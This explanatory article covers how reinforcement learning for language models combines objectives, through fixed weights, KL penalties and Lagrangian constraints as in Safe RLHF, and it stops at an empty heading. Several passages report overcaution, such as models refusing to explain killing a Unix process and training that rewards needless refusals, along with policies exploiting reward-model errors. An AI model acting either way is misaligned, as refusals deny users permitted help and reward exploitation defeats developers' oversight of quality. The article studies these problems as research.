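# Which training objectives should be constraints rather than rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

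## How several objectives are combined when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to prompts, an automatic procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. They nearly always want responses that meet several objectives at once, including being helpful, correct and harmless, stopping when the question is covered, and using a format other software can read. But the standard algorithms use a single number per response. Much of the design of a training run therefore involves deciding how to combine the objectives into that number, and whether all of them should be included.

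### From sampled responses to an update

Researchers use "policy" to mean the language model being trained. The policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities. This setting is simpler than most reinforcement learning. A program learning to run a thermostat, for example, acts, observes the room warming or cooling, and acts again. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual setup for language models, in which the prompt comes from a dataset, the policy writes one response, and the whole response receives a single score, even if it contains thousands of tokens (the word fragments that the model generates one at a time).

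That score usually comes from a reward model or an automatic checker. A reward model is a second network that developers train on pairs of responses people have compared. It predicts how much people would like a given response, and its errors add to those of the people who made the comparisons. An automatic checker compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs a program against tests. Checkers are harder to exploit, but they cover only tasks with checkable answers.

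Whatever the scorer, the goal is a high average score. Writing $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $r$ for the score, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, organize a whole survey around this expression, because the policy-gradient methods in use today all optimize some version of it. The obstacle is that summing over every possible response is hopeless. A standard identity gets around it by rewriting the gradient as an average that one can estimate from samples:

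$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,].$$

The method samples responses and raises the probability of each in proportion to its score. Subtracting a baseline from the score, such as the average score for that prompt, leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate much less noisy. The score minus the baseline is the response's advantage. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

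Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the dominant algorithm in early large-scale training on human feedback, adds a safeguard against overly large steps. It samples a batch of responses and takes a few gradient steps on them. At each step, it computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. If a token has a positive advantage and its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, its term in the objective becomes constant, so it contributes no gradient. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage when its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. PPO takes its baseline from a value function, a separate network that predicts the final score from each point in the response and is typically about as large as the policy.

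*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping and drops the value function. Its reasons were memory, and the awkwardness of training a token-by-token predictor when only the last token carries a score. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and lets the group supply the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

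Every token of response $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with four responses scoring 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so the advantage is roughly +0.9 for the two responses scoring 1, −0.3 for the one scoring 0.5, and −1.5 for the one scoring 0. Because only comparisons within the group matter, adding 10 to all four scores would change nothing. If all four responses had scored the same, the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

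### Staying close to the starting point

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from something that already works, and a policy can lose a good deal of that in pursuit of a score. A reward model adds a second worry. It learned from a certain kind of text, and as the policy drifts away from that kind of text the scores become less trustworthy; eventually they can rise while real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, most often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

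$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,].$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two give identical probabilities. People often call it a distance, although it is not symmetric. Because it averages over the policy's own responses, it is largest when the policy favours responses to which the reference model gave low probability. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the policy gives the first a probability of 0.9. The divergence is about 0.37 if the reference model gave that response a probability of 0.5, and about 3.8 if it gave 0.01, even though the policy's final behaviour is the same in both cases.

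The common objective then reads

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where a larger coefficient $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* presented it puts the penalty directly into the training loss, with $\beta = 0.04$. The choice of coefficient is not a detail: the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, lists it among the settings that can materially change how the finished model behaves.

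Even a run with a single reward model therefore combines two quantities, the reward and the KL penalty. Practice on the KL term has also varied more than its standard formula suggests. According to Lambert, original implementations used controllers to steer the divergence toward a chosen value by raising or lowering the penalty. Most current training on human feedback uses a constant penalty, and many recipes for reasoning models omit it. Developers can likewise steer any other signal toward a target, penalize it at a fixed rate or drop it from training.

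### A weight, a threshold, or nothing

The simplest way to handle a second signal is to add it to the first. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the standard version for GRPO with $n$ rewards: multiply each by a weight, sum them,

$$r_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, r_k,$$

and standardize the total within the group as if it had been one reward all along. This is fixed weighting, also known as scalarization. Shen and colleagues regard it as more or less forced by the mathematics: a single scalar reward has no room for correctness, format, fluency, safety and preference until someone boils them down to a weighted sum. Their example is Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model whose developers added a weighted length reward to the score for the answer. Bista describes a longer mix, with terms for the answer, the reasoning process, format, safety and length. Girgis, de Schaetzen and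 colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call it common practice in fine-tuning large models to set such weights by hand and leave them alone for the whole run.

A fixed weight sets an exchange rate between two objectives. Suppose the total reward is helpfulness minus twice the harm score. A response that is one unit more harmful than another then gets a higher total whenever it is also more than two units more helpful. This trade-off stays the same throughout training, however common harmful responses are. The formula doesn't determine how much harm the finished policy will do, because that also depends on the prompts, the model's capabilities, and how the two scores are scaled. Reward models have no natural unit, so a weight of 2 means little by itself. The developer chooses a weight, trains the model, measures the result, and tries another weight if the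 result is bad.

Developers often choose to leave a signal out of training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains a model on mathematics with correctness as the only reward. It avoids format rewards because they can hinder exploration, and it omits the KL penalty for much the same reason. *LANG* (2026), on multilingual reasoning, also sets the KL coefficient to zero and describes this as common practice. However, a property left out of the reward can still change during training, and response length is a familiar example. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that reinforcement learning for better answers can also make responses excessively long, even though no term in the reward encourages length.

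The remaining option is to name an acceptable level and hold the quantity to it. Liu and colleagues do this for length. They maximize the task reward subject to the condition that the average response be no longer than a budget of $B$ tokens, for instance 2,000:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathrm{length}(y)\,] \le B.$$

The budget applies to the average over all prompts, so the policy can write long responses to olympiad problems and short ones to simple arithmetic. $B$ is in units that an engineer can relate to practical quantities such as response time or computing cost. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats harm in the same way, using a cost model to score harmfulness and limiting the average score. A threshold can also be built into the reward for each response. *LANG* gives a reward of 1 if the language, format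 and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise.

### Good enough for some things, best for one

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, introduced the word "satisfice" in 1956, before machine learning took up the idea of aiming for "good enough". The word blends "satisfy" and "suffice", and describes a pattern he had begun writing about in the 1940s. Economic theory of the time assumed that people maximize. Simon thought that real organisms have too little information and computing capacity to do that, so they search until they find an acceptable option and then stop. The threshold for what is acceptable can change with experience.

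In Simon's original account of satisficing, the decision maker stops because the true optimum cannot be found. In language-model training, the optimizer can keep raising a score, often well past the point where this is useful, and the developer wants it to stop. A policy trained under a threshold satisfices on that score while still maximizing another quantity.

The mathematics for this combination is older than language models. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning: a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and a reward. (For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token.) A constrained Markov decision process has several reward functions $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_n$ where the ordinary kind has one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog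 post on the theory, defines the problem as finding a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(r_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(r_i) \ge \theta_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,n,$$

where $V^\pi(r_i)$ is the total reward of type $i$ that the policy collects on average and $\theta_i$ is the threshold for it. So one return goes as high as it can, and each of the others only has to reach its threshold. Work on safety generally turns the constraints around and speaks of costs that must stay below a limit, which comes to the same thing with the sign flipped. A policy that meets every constraint is feasible. There may be none, as when a developer demands perfect accuracy on hard mathematics in ten tokens.

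Gradient methods cannot use "subject to" directly. The classical way out folds the constraints into the objective with the help of one extra number per constraint, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$. With $J_R$ for the expected reward, $J_{C_k}$ for the expected cost of type $k$ and $d_k$ for its limit, Girgis and colleagues write the result, the Lagrangian, as

$$\max_\pi \, \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \left[\, J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k} \lambda_k \big( J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k \big) \right].$$

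An example with two policies and one constraint, whose limit is 0.1, shows why this reproduces the original problem. Policy A has a cost of 0.3, so the bracket becomes its reward minus $0.2\lambda$. The inner minimization can make $\lambda$ arbitrarily large, so the value of policy A is minus infinity. Policy B has a cost of 0.05, so the bracket becomes its reward plus $0.05\lambda$. This is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, so the value of policy B is its reward. The outer maximization therefore selects the feasible policy with the highest reward, provided a feasible policy exists.

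No one runs the inner minimization to infinity in practice. Primal-dual training alternates two small steps. With the multiplier held still, the policy takes an ordinary reinforcement-learning step on the reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the response's cost. Then the multiplier moves in proportion to how far the latest batch missed the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{\,0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\,\},$$

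with $\hat{J}_C$ the measured average cost and $\eta$ a step size. The threshold $d$ appears only in this second step. In the policy's own step it would add the same amount, $\lambda d$, to the reward of every response, and a constant has no effect on which responses come out ahead. All the policy ever encounters is a price on violations, and the price changes over time.

### The multiplier by hand

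Girgis and colleagues use costs that are 1 if a response breaks a rule and 0 if it does not. The average cost is therefore the violation rate, and a limit of 0.1 means that at most one response in ten may break the rule. For example, suppose that a response earns a reward of 1 for solving the task, the step size is 1, the multiplier starts at 0, and four successive batches have violation rates of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05.

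| Measured violation rate | Rate minus limit | New multiplier | Net reward for solving the task while breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Before the first update, violations carried no penalty, so a solution that broke the rule scored the same as one that followed it. With the multiplier at 0.4, the solution that followed the rule still scores 1, but the one that broke it scores 0.6. When both are sampled for the same prompt, the one that followed the rule now gets the higher advantage, so training shifts probability toward it.

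The violation rate falls to 0.3 in the second batch, but the multiplier still increases because that rate is three times the developer's limit. The penalty for a violation is now 0.6. A solution that breaks the rule still earns more than a clean failure, which earns 0. If the multiplier had risen above 1, the clean failure would have earned more.

In the third batch the violation rate is exactly at the limit, so the multiplier stays at 0.6. The penalty should remain, because removing it as soon as the policy complied would restore the conditions under which half of all responses broke the rule. In the fourth batch the rate is below the limit, and the multiplier falls to 0.55. The slightly smaller penalty lets the policy use some of its allowed violations on prompts where breaking the rule brings a lot of reward. If the rate stayed at 0.05, the multiplier would reach zero after eleven more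 updates, and from then on the policy would train on the task reward alone.

Since the multiplier never hit zero along the way, its final value is the sum of the differences between the violation rate and the limit, 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.55. Early violations therefore still affect the multiplier many updates later. When the limit is low, the multiplier can also rise much faster than it can fall. Under a limit of 0.1, it can rise by as much as 0.9 in one update but fall by at most 0.1, so it takes a while to come down after a bad start. A multiplier that reacts late can make the violation rate swing above and below the limit.

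A developer using a fixed penalty weight could have set it to 0.55 at the outset and observed the resulting violation rate. The developer in the example instead set a violation limit of 0.1 and let training find the weight. Both approaches require someone to choose a number. A limit of "one response in ten" is easier to discuss with people outside the training team than a weight of "0.55 reward points per violation", but that does not make it the right limit, and the same arithmetic works for an arbitrary one.

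The effect of an objective's role in training is easiest to see with harm. As Dai and colleagues point out, a model that refuses to answer can count as safe while being useless. If harmlessness is a reward with a fixed weight, further refusals can still earn reward after the model is already safe enough. If harm is instead constrained, the pressure to refuse eases once the policy is within the limit. If harm is left out of training, a dangerous answer that a reward model rates as helpful is rewarded like any other helpful answer. The same helpfulness and harm scorers can therefore produce three quite different assistants. However, at each step of primal-dual training the policy maximizes a weighted sum, with the current multiplier as the weight, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have worked just as well. It remains to be settled which signals a developer should maximize, which should only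 have to be good enough, which belong outside training, and how much these choices change the resulting model.

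## The case for a single weighted reward

The theoretical argument for combining all training objectives into one reward goes back to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. If the hypothesis is right, some single reward captures what a developer wants from a helpful, harmless and concise model, even if nobody has written it down. A weighted sum is a natural first attempt at writing it down.

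### When one number is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. It treats a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does. A policy's responses to a set of prompts form such a distribution. The paper proves that some reward reproduces the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

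Four of the axioms come from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of distributions. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery with the same odds between B and C, whatever C is. Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about how value accumulates over time, which lets the reward depend only on the latest step, but this axiom is unnecessary when the score is based on the whole response.

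Constrained goals violate independence. In Bowling and colleagues' example, the agent should maximize a first reward while keeping the average of a second at zero or above. Option A yields first and second rewards of 1 and −1 half the time, and 0 and 1 the other half. It averages 0.5 and 0, which meets the requirement. Option B always yields 1 and −1, which fails it, so A is better. If each option is mixed half and half with C, which always yields 0 and 1, the mixture with A averages 0.25 and 0.5, and the mixture with B averages 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the requirement, but the one with B earns more of the first reward, so the preference flips.

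No single reward can therefore rank all policies as a constraint does. But training only needs a reward whose best policy is the right one, and whether fixed weights can supply such a reward is a separate mathematical question. A defender of the single reward can also reply that the flip counts against the constraint, because a limit on average harm makes a dangerous answer acceptable when the model was unusually careful on other prompts. Someone who thinks each harmful answer does a certain amount of damage already has a weight for it in mind.

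Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for constraints wherever a requirement is non-negotiable, but they accept that a hard limit can be sharper than the problem warrants, particularly for soft preferences and for proxies with no clear threshold. This objection to hard limits is less convincing when the limit comes from outside, such as a phone's memory, because a model that exceeds it does not ship, however good it is otherwise.

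Other researchers think the same difficulty refutes the hypothesis. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action can express some multi-objective and risk-averse tasks. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), David Abel, a co-author of the 2023 theorem, joined Ho and Harutyunyan in listing the hypothesis among the field's dogmas. Much of the dispute is over whether a preference that violates the axioms still counts as a goal. A more immediate problem for someone training a language model is that the theorem establishes that a suitable reward exists but gives no reason to expect it to be a weighted sum of the available helpfulness and harm scores.

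### Simplicity, and what developers do with it

Most people who add up rewards probably do it because it is easy, not because of any axioms. Ramirez and colleagues note that a weighted sum gives one objective that a standard optimizer can handle, requires little beyond differentiability, and takes about as much compute per step as training with no constraint. Moderate tuning often gives an acceptable trade-off.

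To use a single weighted reward in an algorithm such as GRPO, a developer changes only the reward code. Enforcing a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier requires a step size and starting value for the multiplier, and an estimate of average cost from every batch. Because the multiplier changes during training, a fall in the total reward can come from a higher multiplier rather than a worse policy. With fixed weights, a developer can compare totals from any two points in the run.

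A single weighted reward saves little computation, though. Ramirez and colleagues timed both approaches on two small problems, and constrained training took about 5% longer than penalized training on one and under 2% longer on the other. The practical case for a single reward is that it takes less engineering effort and fewer things can go wrong.

Published recipes show that a weighted reward can need little tuning. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code produced responses mixing English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral added a reward of 0.1 when a classifier found the same language throughout, and translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. The mixing largely stopped, and reasoning performance held up. The recipe also has a soft penalty for responses that approach the maximum length. *ReasonXL* (2026) trains models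 to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, using the same weights for all four languages, 0.2 for using the right language and 0.1 for format.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on answering questions in one language from evidence in English, describes the rule of thumb used to set its reward weights. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and every weight started at 1. The developers then halved the weight on the language reward because that reward could dominate early training and reduce the model's use of evidence. They kept a weight of 1 on the other two rewards, which are for grounding the answer in the evidence.

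Language and format suit a single weighted reward. A model can usually answer in the right language without losing much accuracy, so a wide range of weights will work. A weighted sum becomes harder to manage as more signals are added. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes documents, describes a reward with 34 components and weights set separately for each run. The model's developers found that subtracting a penalty for short outputs could make an empty page score higher than half a page of correct text. For short outputs, they instead multiply the content scores by a factor that shrinks when the length is wrong.

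### Evidence from multi-task learning

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, have had a similar argument. Many proposed methods that rebalance the tasks during training by changing each task's weight or altering conflicting gradients. Two 2022 studies tested whether these methods beat a plain weighted sum.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate from English into two languages. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying a fixed weight, and plotted the trade-off between the languages. With French and Chinese, every balancing method gave results on the same curve as the fixed weights. In most runs the adaptive weights barely changed. With French and Romanian, which had far less data, fixed weights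 of roughly 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages, and none of the balancing methods reached that solution. The methods that needed a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Using that computation for a larger model improved the whole trade-off curve.

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) added up the losses without tuning their weights. With standard regularization, this matched specialized methods for balancing losses on three image benchmarks. In reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, no balancing method was significantly better than the sum on either 10 or 50 tasks. A 50-task run took about 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with three of the alternatives. The rewards did need normalizing first,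 and Kurin and colleagues suspect that earlier work found the plain sum so weak because it skipped this step.

A new method can look good because researchers did not tune the simple baseline. Xin and colleagues found that testing only three widely spaced learning rates introduced six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. This is also a concern when comparing an adaptive multiplier with a single fixed coefficient.

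The rest applies less well to language models. Meta-World tasks are separate environments, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness must often be traded off within a single response. Translation models learn from reference translations, whereas a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors. Most importantly, the balancing methods were designed to find a better trade-off, and none had to meet a threshold. A constrained method targets one point on the trade-off curve, such as the point where a tenth of responses break a rule. A sweep of fixed weights may include a point close to it, but every weight requires a full training run.

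### A fixed penalty that starts at a threshold

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the coefficient fixed and change what it multiplies. Their starting point is Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues that limits average harm with an adaptive multiplier. With $J_R$ for expected reward, $J_C$ for expected cost and $d$ for the limit, the new objective is

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\{0,\; J_C(\theta) - d\}.$$

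The penalty is zero while expected cost is within the limit and grows in proportion to the excess above it. Such a penalty is called rectified. Away from the limit itself, the gradient of the objective is

$$\nabla J_R(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbf{1}[J_C(\theta) > d]\, \nabla J_C(\theta),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. In training, the average cost of the current batch decides whether the second term is on. Unlike a multiplier, the penalty has no memory of earlier violations.

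A small example shows why this is more forgiving than an ordinary fixed penalty. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the highest reward available at an average cost of $c$ is $2c - c^2$, so allowing more harm raises the reward by less and less. The table gives the average cost of the best policy under each penalty.

| Coefficient | Ordinary fixed penalty | Rectified penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
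| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.10 |

At the limit, allowing slightly more harm raises reward by 1.8 per unit of harm. An ordinary penalty must have a weight of exactly 1.8 to hold harm at the limit, since a larger weight reduces both harm and reward further. A rectified penalty can have any weight of 1.8 or more, because it applies only when harm exceeds the limit.

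Pandit and colleagues prove a more general bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and at least one policy meets the limit. That policy has no penalty, so its total is at least 0. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than $\varepsilon$ has a penalty of more than $\lambda\varepsilon$. If $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, this penalty is larger than any reward the policy could receive, so its total is negative and it cannot be the best policy. For example, if $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, then $\lambda = 20$ is enough. The published theorem also allows negative rewards, but then this argument needs a $\lambda$ twice as large. The bound applies to the best policy under the objective, which training may not find. Pandit and colleagues also chose their own $\lambda$ of 20 by experiment, without using $R_{\max}$.

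Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model, which had been trained partly on comparisons between responses, with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the new system to Safe RLHF on harmlessness 677 times to 455, with 40 ties, and on helpfulness 602 times to 503, with 67 ties. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained all four combinations and had people judge the responses to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests.

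| Cost model | Treatment of cost | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The rectified penalty scored higher on safety with either cost model, by 10.5 percentage points with the old one and 20.5 with the new. A separate safety classifier ranked the four systems in the same order. The results are encouraging for fixed coefficients, but the multi-task lesson applies. The new classifier scores harm on a different scale from the old cost model, so the multiplier in the third row may have needed retuning. No run used an ordinary fixed weight, so it is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the threshold and how much from the large coefficient of 20.

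When Pandit and colleagues raised the coefficient to 30, every response they plotted scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. In the worked example, only the ordinary penalty has this effect. They also list the threshold as −0.4 or −0.5, although their cost model produces probabilities between 0 and 1. If training used those probabilities directly, every batch exceeded the threshold, the penalty never switched off, and the method was in effect an ordinary fixed weight. A negative threshold would make sense if training used a different scale, such as the classifier's raw output.

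As designed, the rectified penalty keeps the threshold and drops only the adaptive multiplier. For this reason, Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism and count them among the principled methods of constrained optimization. If the rectified penalty works, that supports using fixed coefficients, but not removing the threshold.

### The level that a weight leaves open

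An ordinary weight does not set the level of harm or length that results, so a developer who wants a particular level has to search for the weight that produces it. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, the goal was to remove half of a network's parameters. Even with a systematic search, it took seven complete training runs to find a coefficient that came within one percentage point of the target. Seven runs of a large language model could use up a developer's entire training budget.

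Giving an objective more weight does not reliably raise its score either. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares equal weights on three aspects of quality with weightings that favour one aspect three to one over each of the others. The score for correct syntax fell from 0.926 with equal weights to 0.662 when syntax received 60% of the total weight. The other two uneven weightings also did worse than equal weights on every aspect, including the one they favoured. The success of equal weights gives some support to using a simple sum, but a developer who needed a syntax score of 0.95 would not have known whether to raise or lower the weight on syntax.

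A weight also makes a requirement easy to relax without anyone noticing. Raising a harm limit from 1% to 2% is a visible decision that someone may have to defend. Lowering a harm coefficient can have the same effect on the finished model, but it looks like routine tuning.

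## The case for making safety a constraint

Ramirez and colleagues argue that this difference in visibility matters for accountability. An outsider can check whether the finished model meets a stated limit, such as "at most 1% of responses may be harmful", and anyone who thinks 1% is too high can argue for a lower figure. With a fixed weight, the developer can still measure how much harm the model does, but has no stated level to compare the measurement with. In one of their examples, a language model that must produce no unsafe responses is trained with a penalty. It may still produce a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, although nobody decided to allow that trade.

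Instructions for building a weapon don't become acceptable by being clear and complete, so letting helpfulness offset harm looks wrong for dangerous responses. For responses that are already safe, extra harmlessness is worth very little, and the easiest way to get more of it is to refuse. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, mention reports of models that would not explain how to "kill" a Unix process, which only means stopping a program.

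Suppose a cost model gives negative scores to safe responses and positive scores to unsafe ones. A useful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −6, so both are safe. With a fixed weight of 1 on cost, the answer totals 4 and the refusal totals 6, so training favours the refusal. If the developer instead requires an average cost of at most 0, the multiplier on cost falls while the policy is within the limit, and training favours the answer once the multiplier drops below 0.5. A fixed weight of 0.4 would also favour the answer, but it would penalise unsafe responses at that low weight from the first step of training.

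### Labels and a cost model with a meaningful zero

Dai and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with training on human feedback. It starts with crowdworkers, who mark a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and financial crime. They then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

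People who give one overall ranking must weigh helpfulness against safety, and they weigh them differently. Crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single preference. About a third of the separate judgments still conflicted. Dai and colleagues also trained a policy on the single preferences, and it became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

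The reward model $R$ is trained on the helpfulness rankings in the standard way, which assumes that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(R(y_1) - R(y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. That is fine for a reward, but a limit on cost is meaningful only if the scale has a fixed zero.

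The cost model therefore learns from the safety labels as well as the harmlessness rankings. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(C(y_w) - C(y_l))] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(s_w\, C(y_w)) + \log \sigma(s_l\, C(y_l))].$$

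The first term teaches the model to rank responses by harm. The second pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. An unsafe response adds 0.13 to the second term if its cost is 2, but 2.13 if its cost is −2. Dai and colleagues interpret the second term as comparing each response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, where the cost is zero.

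On test data, the sign of the cost matched the human label for 95.62% of responses in the first round of training, but for only about 85% in the second and third. Any limit on cost is subject to these errors.

Dai and colleagues also tried using the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less. By contrast, Safe RLHF became safer when Pandit and colleagues put their classifier into it. A classifier's quality probably matters more than whether it also learns from rankings.

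### From the limit to the training step

Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no practical way to guarantee this, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[C(y,x)] + d \le 0.$$

The threshold for the average cost, $-d$, was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. A stricter threshold makes harmful responses rarer but does not rule them out.

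This threshold is much harder to challenge than the accountability argument suggests, because it is a point on the cost model's scale. If every response had a cost of −3, the cost model's estimate of the chance that each was unsafe would be about 5%. But the average is also −3 if half the responses score −8 and the other half score +2, which is on the unsafe side. Someone outside the project could not tell from the −3 how much harm Dai and colleagues were prepared to accept. A limit on the share of harmful responses would be easier to debate.

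Dai and colleagues then form the usual min-max problem and alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier. When updating the policy, they divide the combined signal $r - \lambda c$ by $1+\lambda$. The weights on reward and cost are then $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which sum to 1. A multiplier of 1 gives each a weight of 0.5, and a multiplier of 9 gives 0.1 to reward and 0.9 to cost. Raising the multiplier therefore shifts weight from reward to cost without making the whole signal larger.

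The division would also shrink the KL penalty as the multiplier rose. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues subtract half of the penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. Writing $\kappa$ for the KL term and $\beta$ for its coefficient,

$$\frac{(r - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\kappa) - \lambda\,(c + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\kappa)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\kappa.$$

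The multiplier cancels out of the last term. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, the effective KL coefficient is 0.05 throughout training.

The multiplier itself changes on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln \lambda_{t+1} = \ln \lambda_t + \alpha\, \lambda_t\, J_C(\theta_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and a moving average of recent costs supplies the estimate of $J_C$. Working with the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive without any clipping. It also makes small multipliers slow to move. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the threshold. A multiplier of 1 rises to 1.083 in one update, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.1008. If a long safe stretch has shrunk the multiplier, it will respond slowly when harm returns.

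### What the Safe RLHF experiments support

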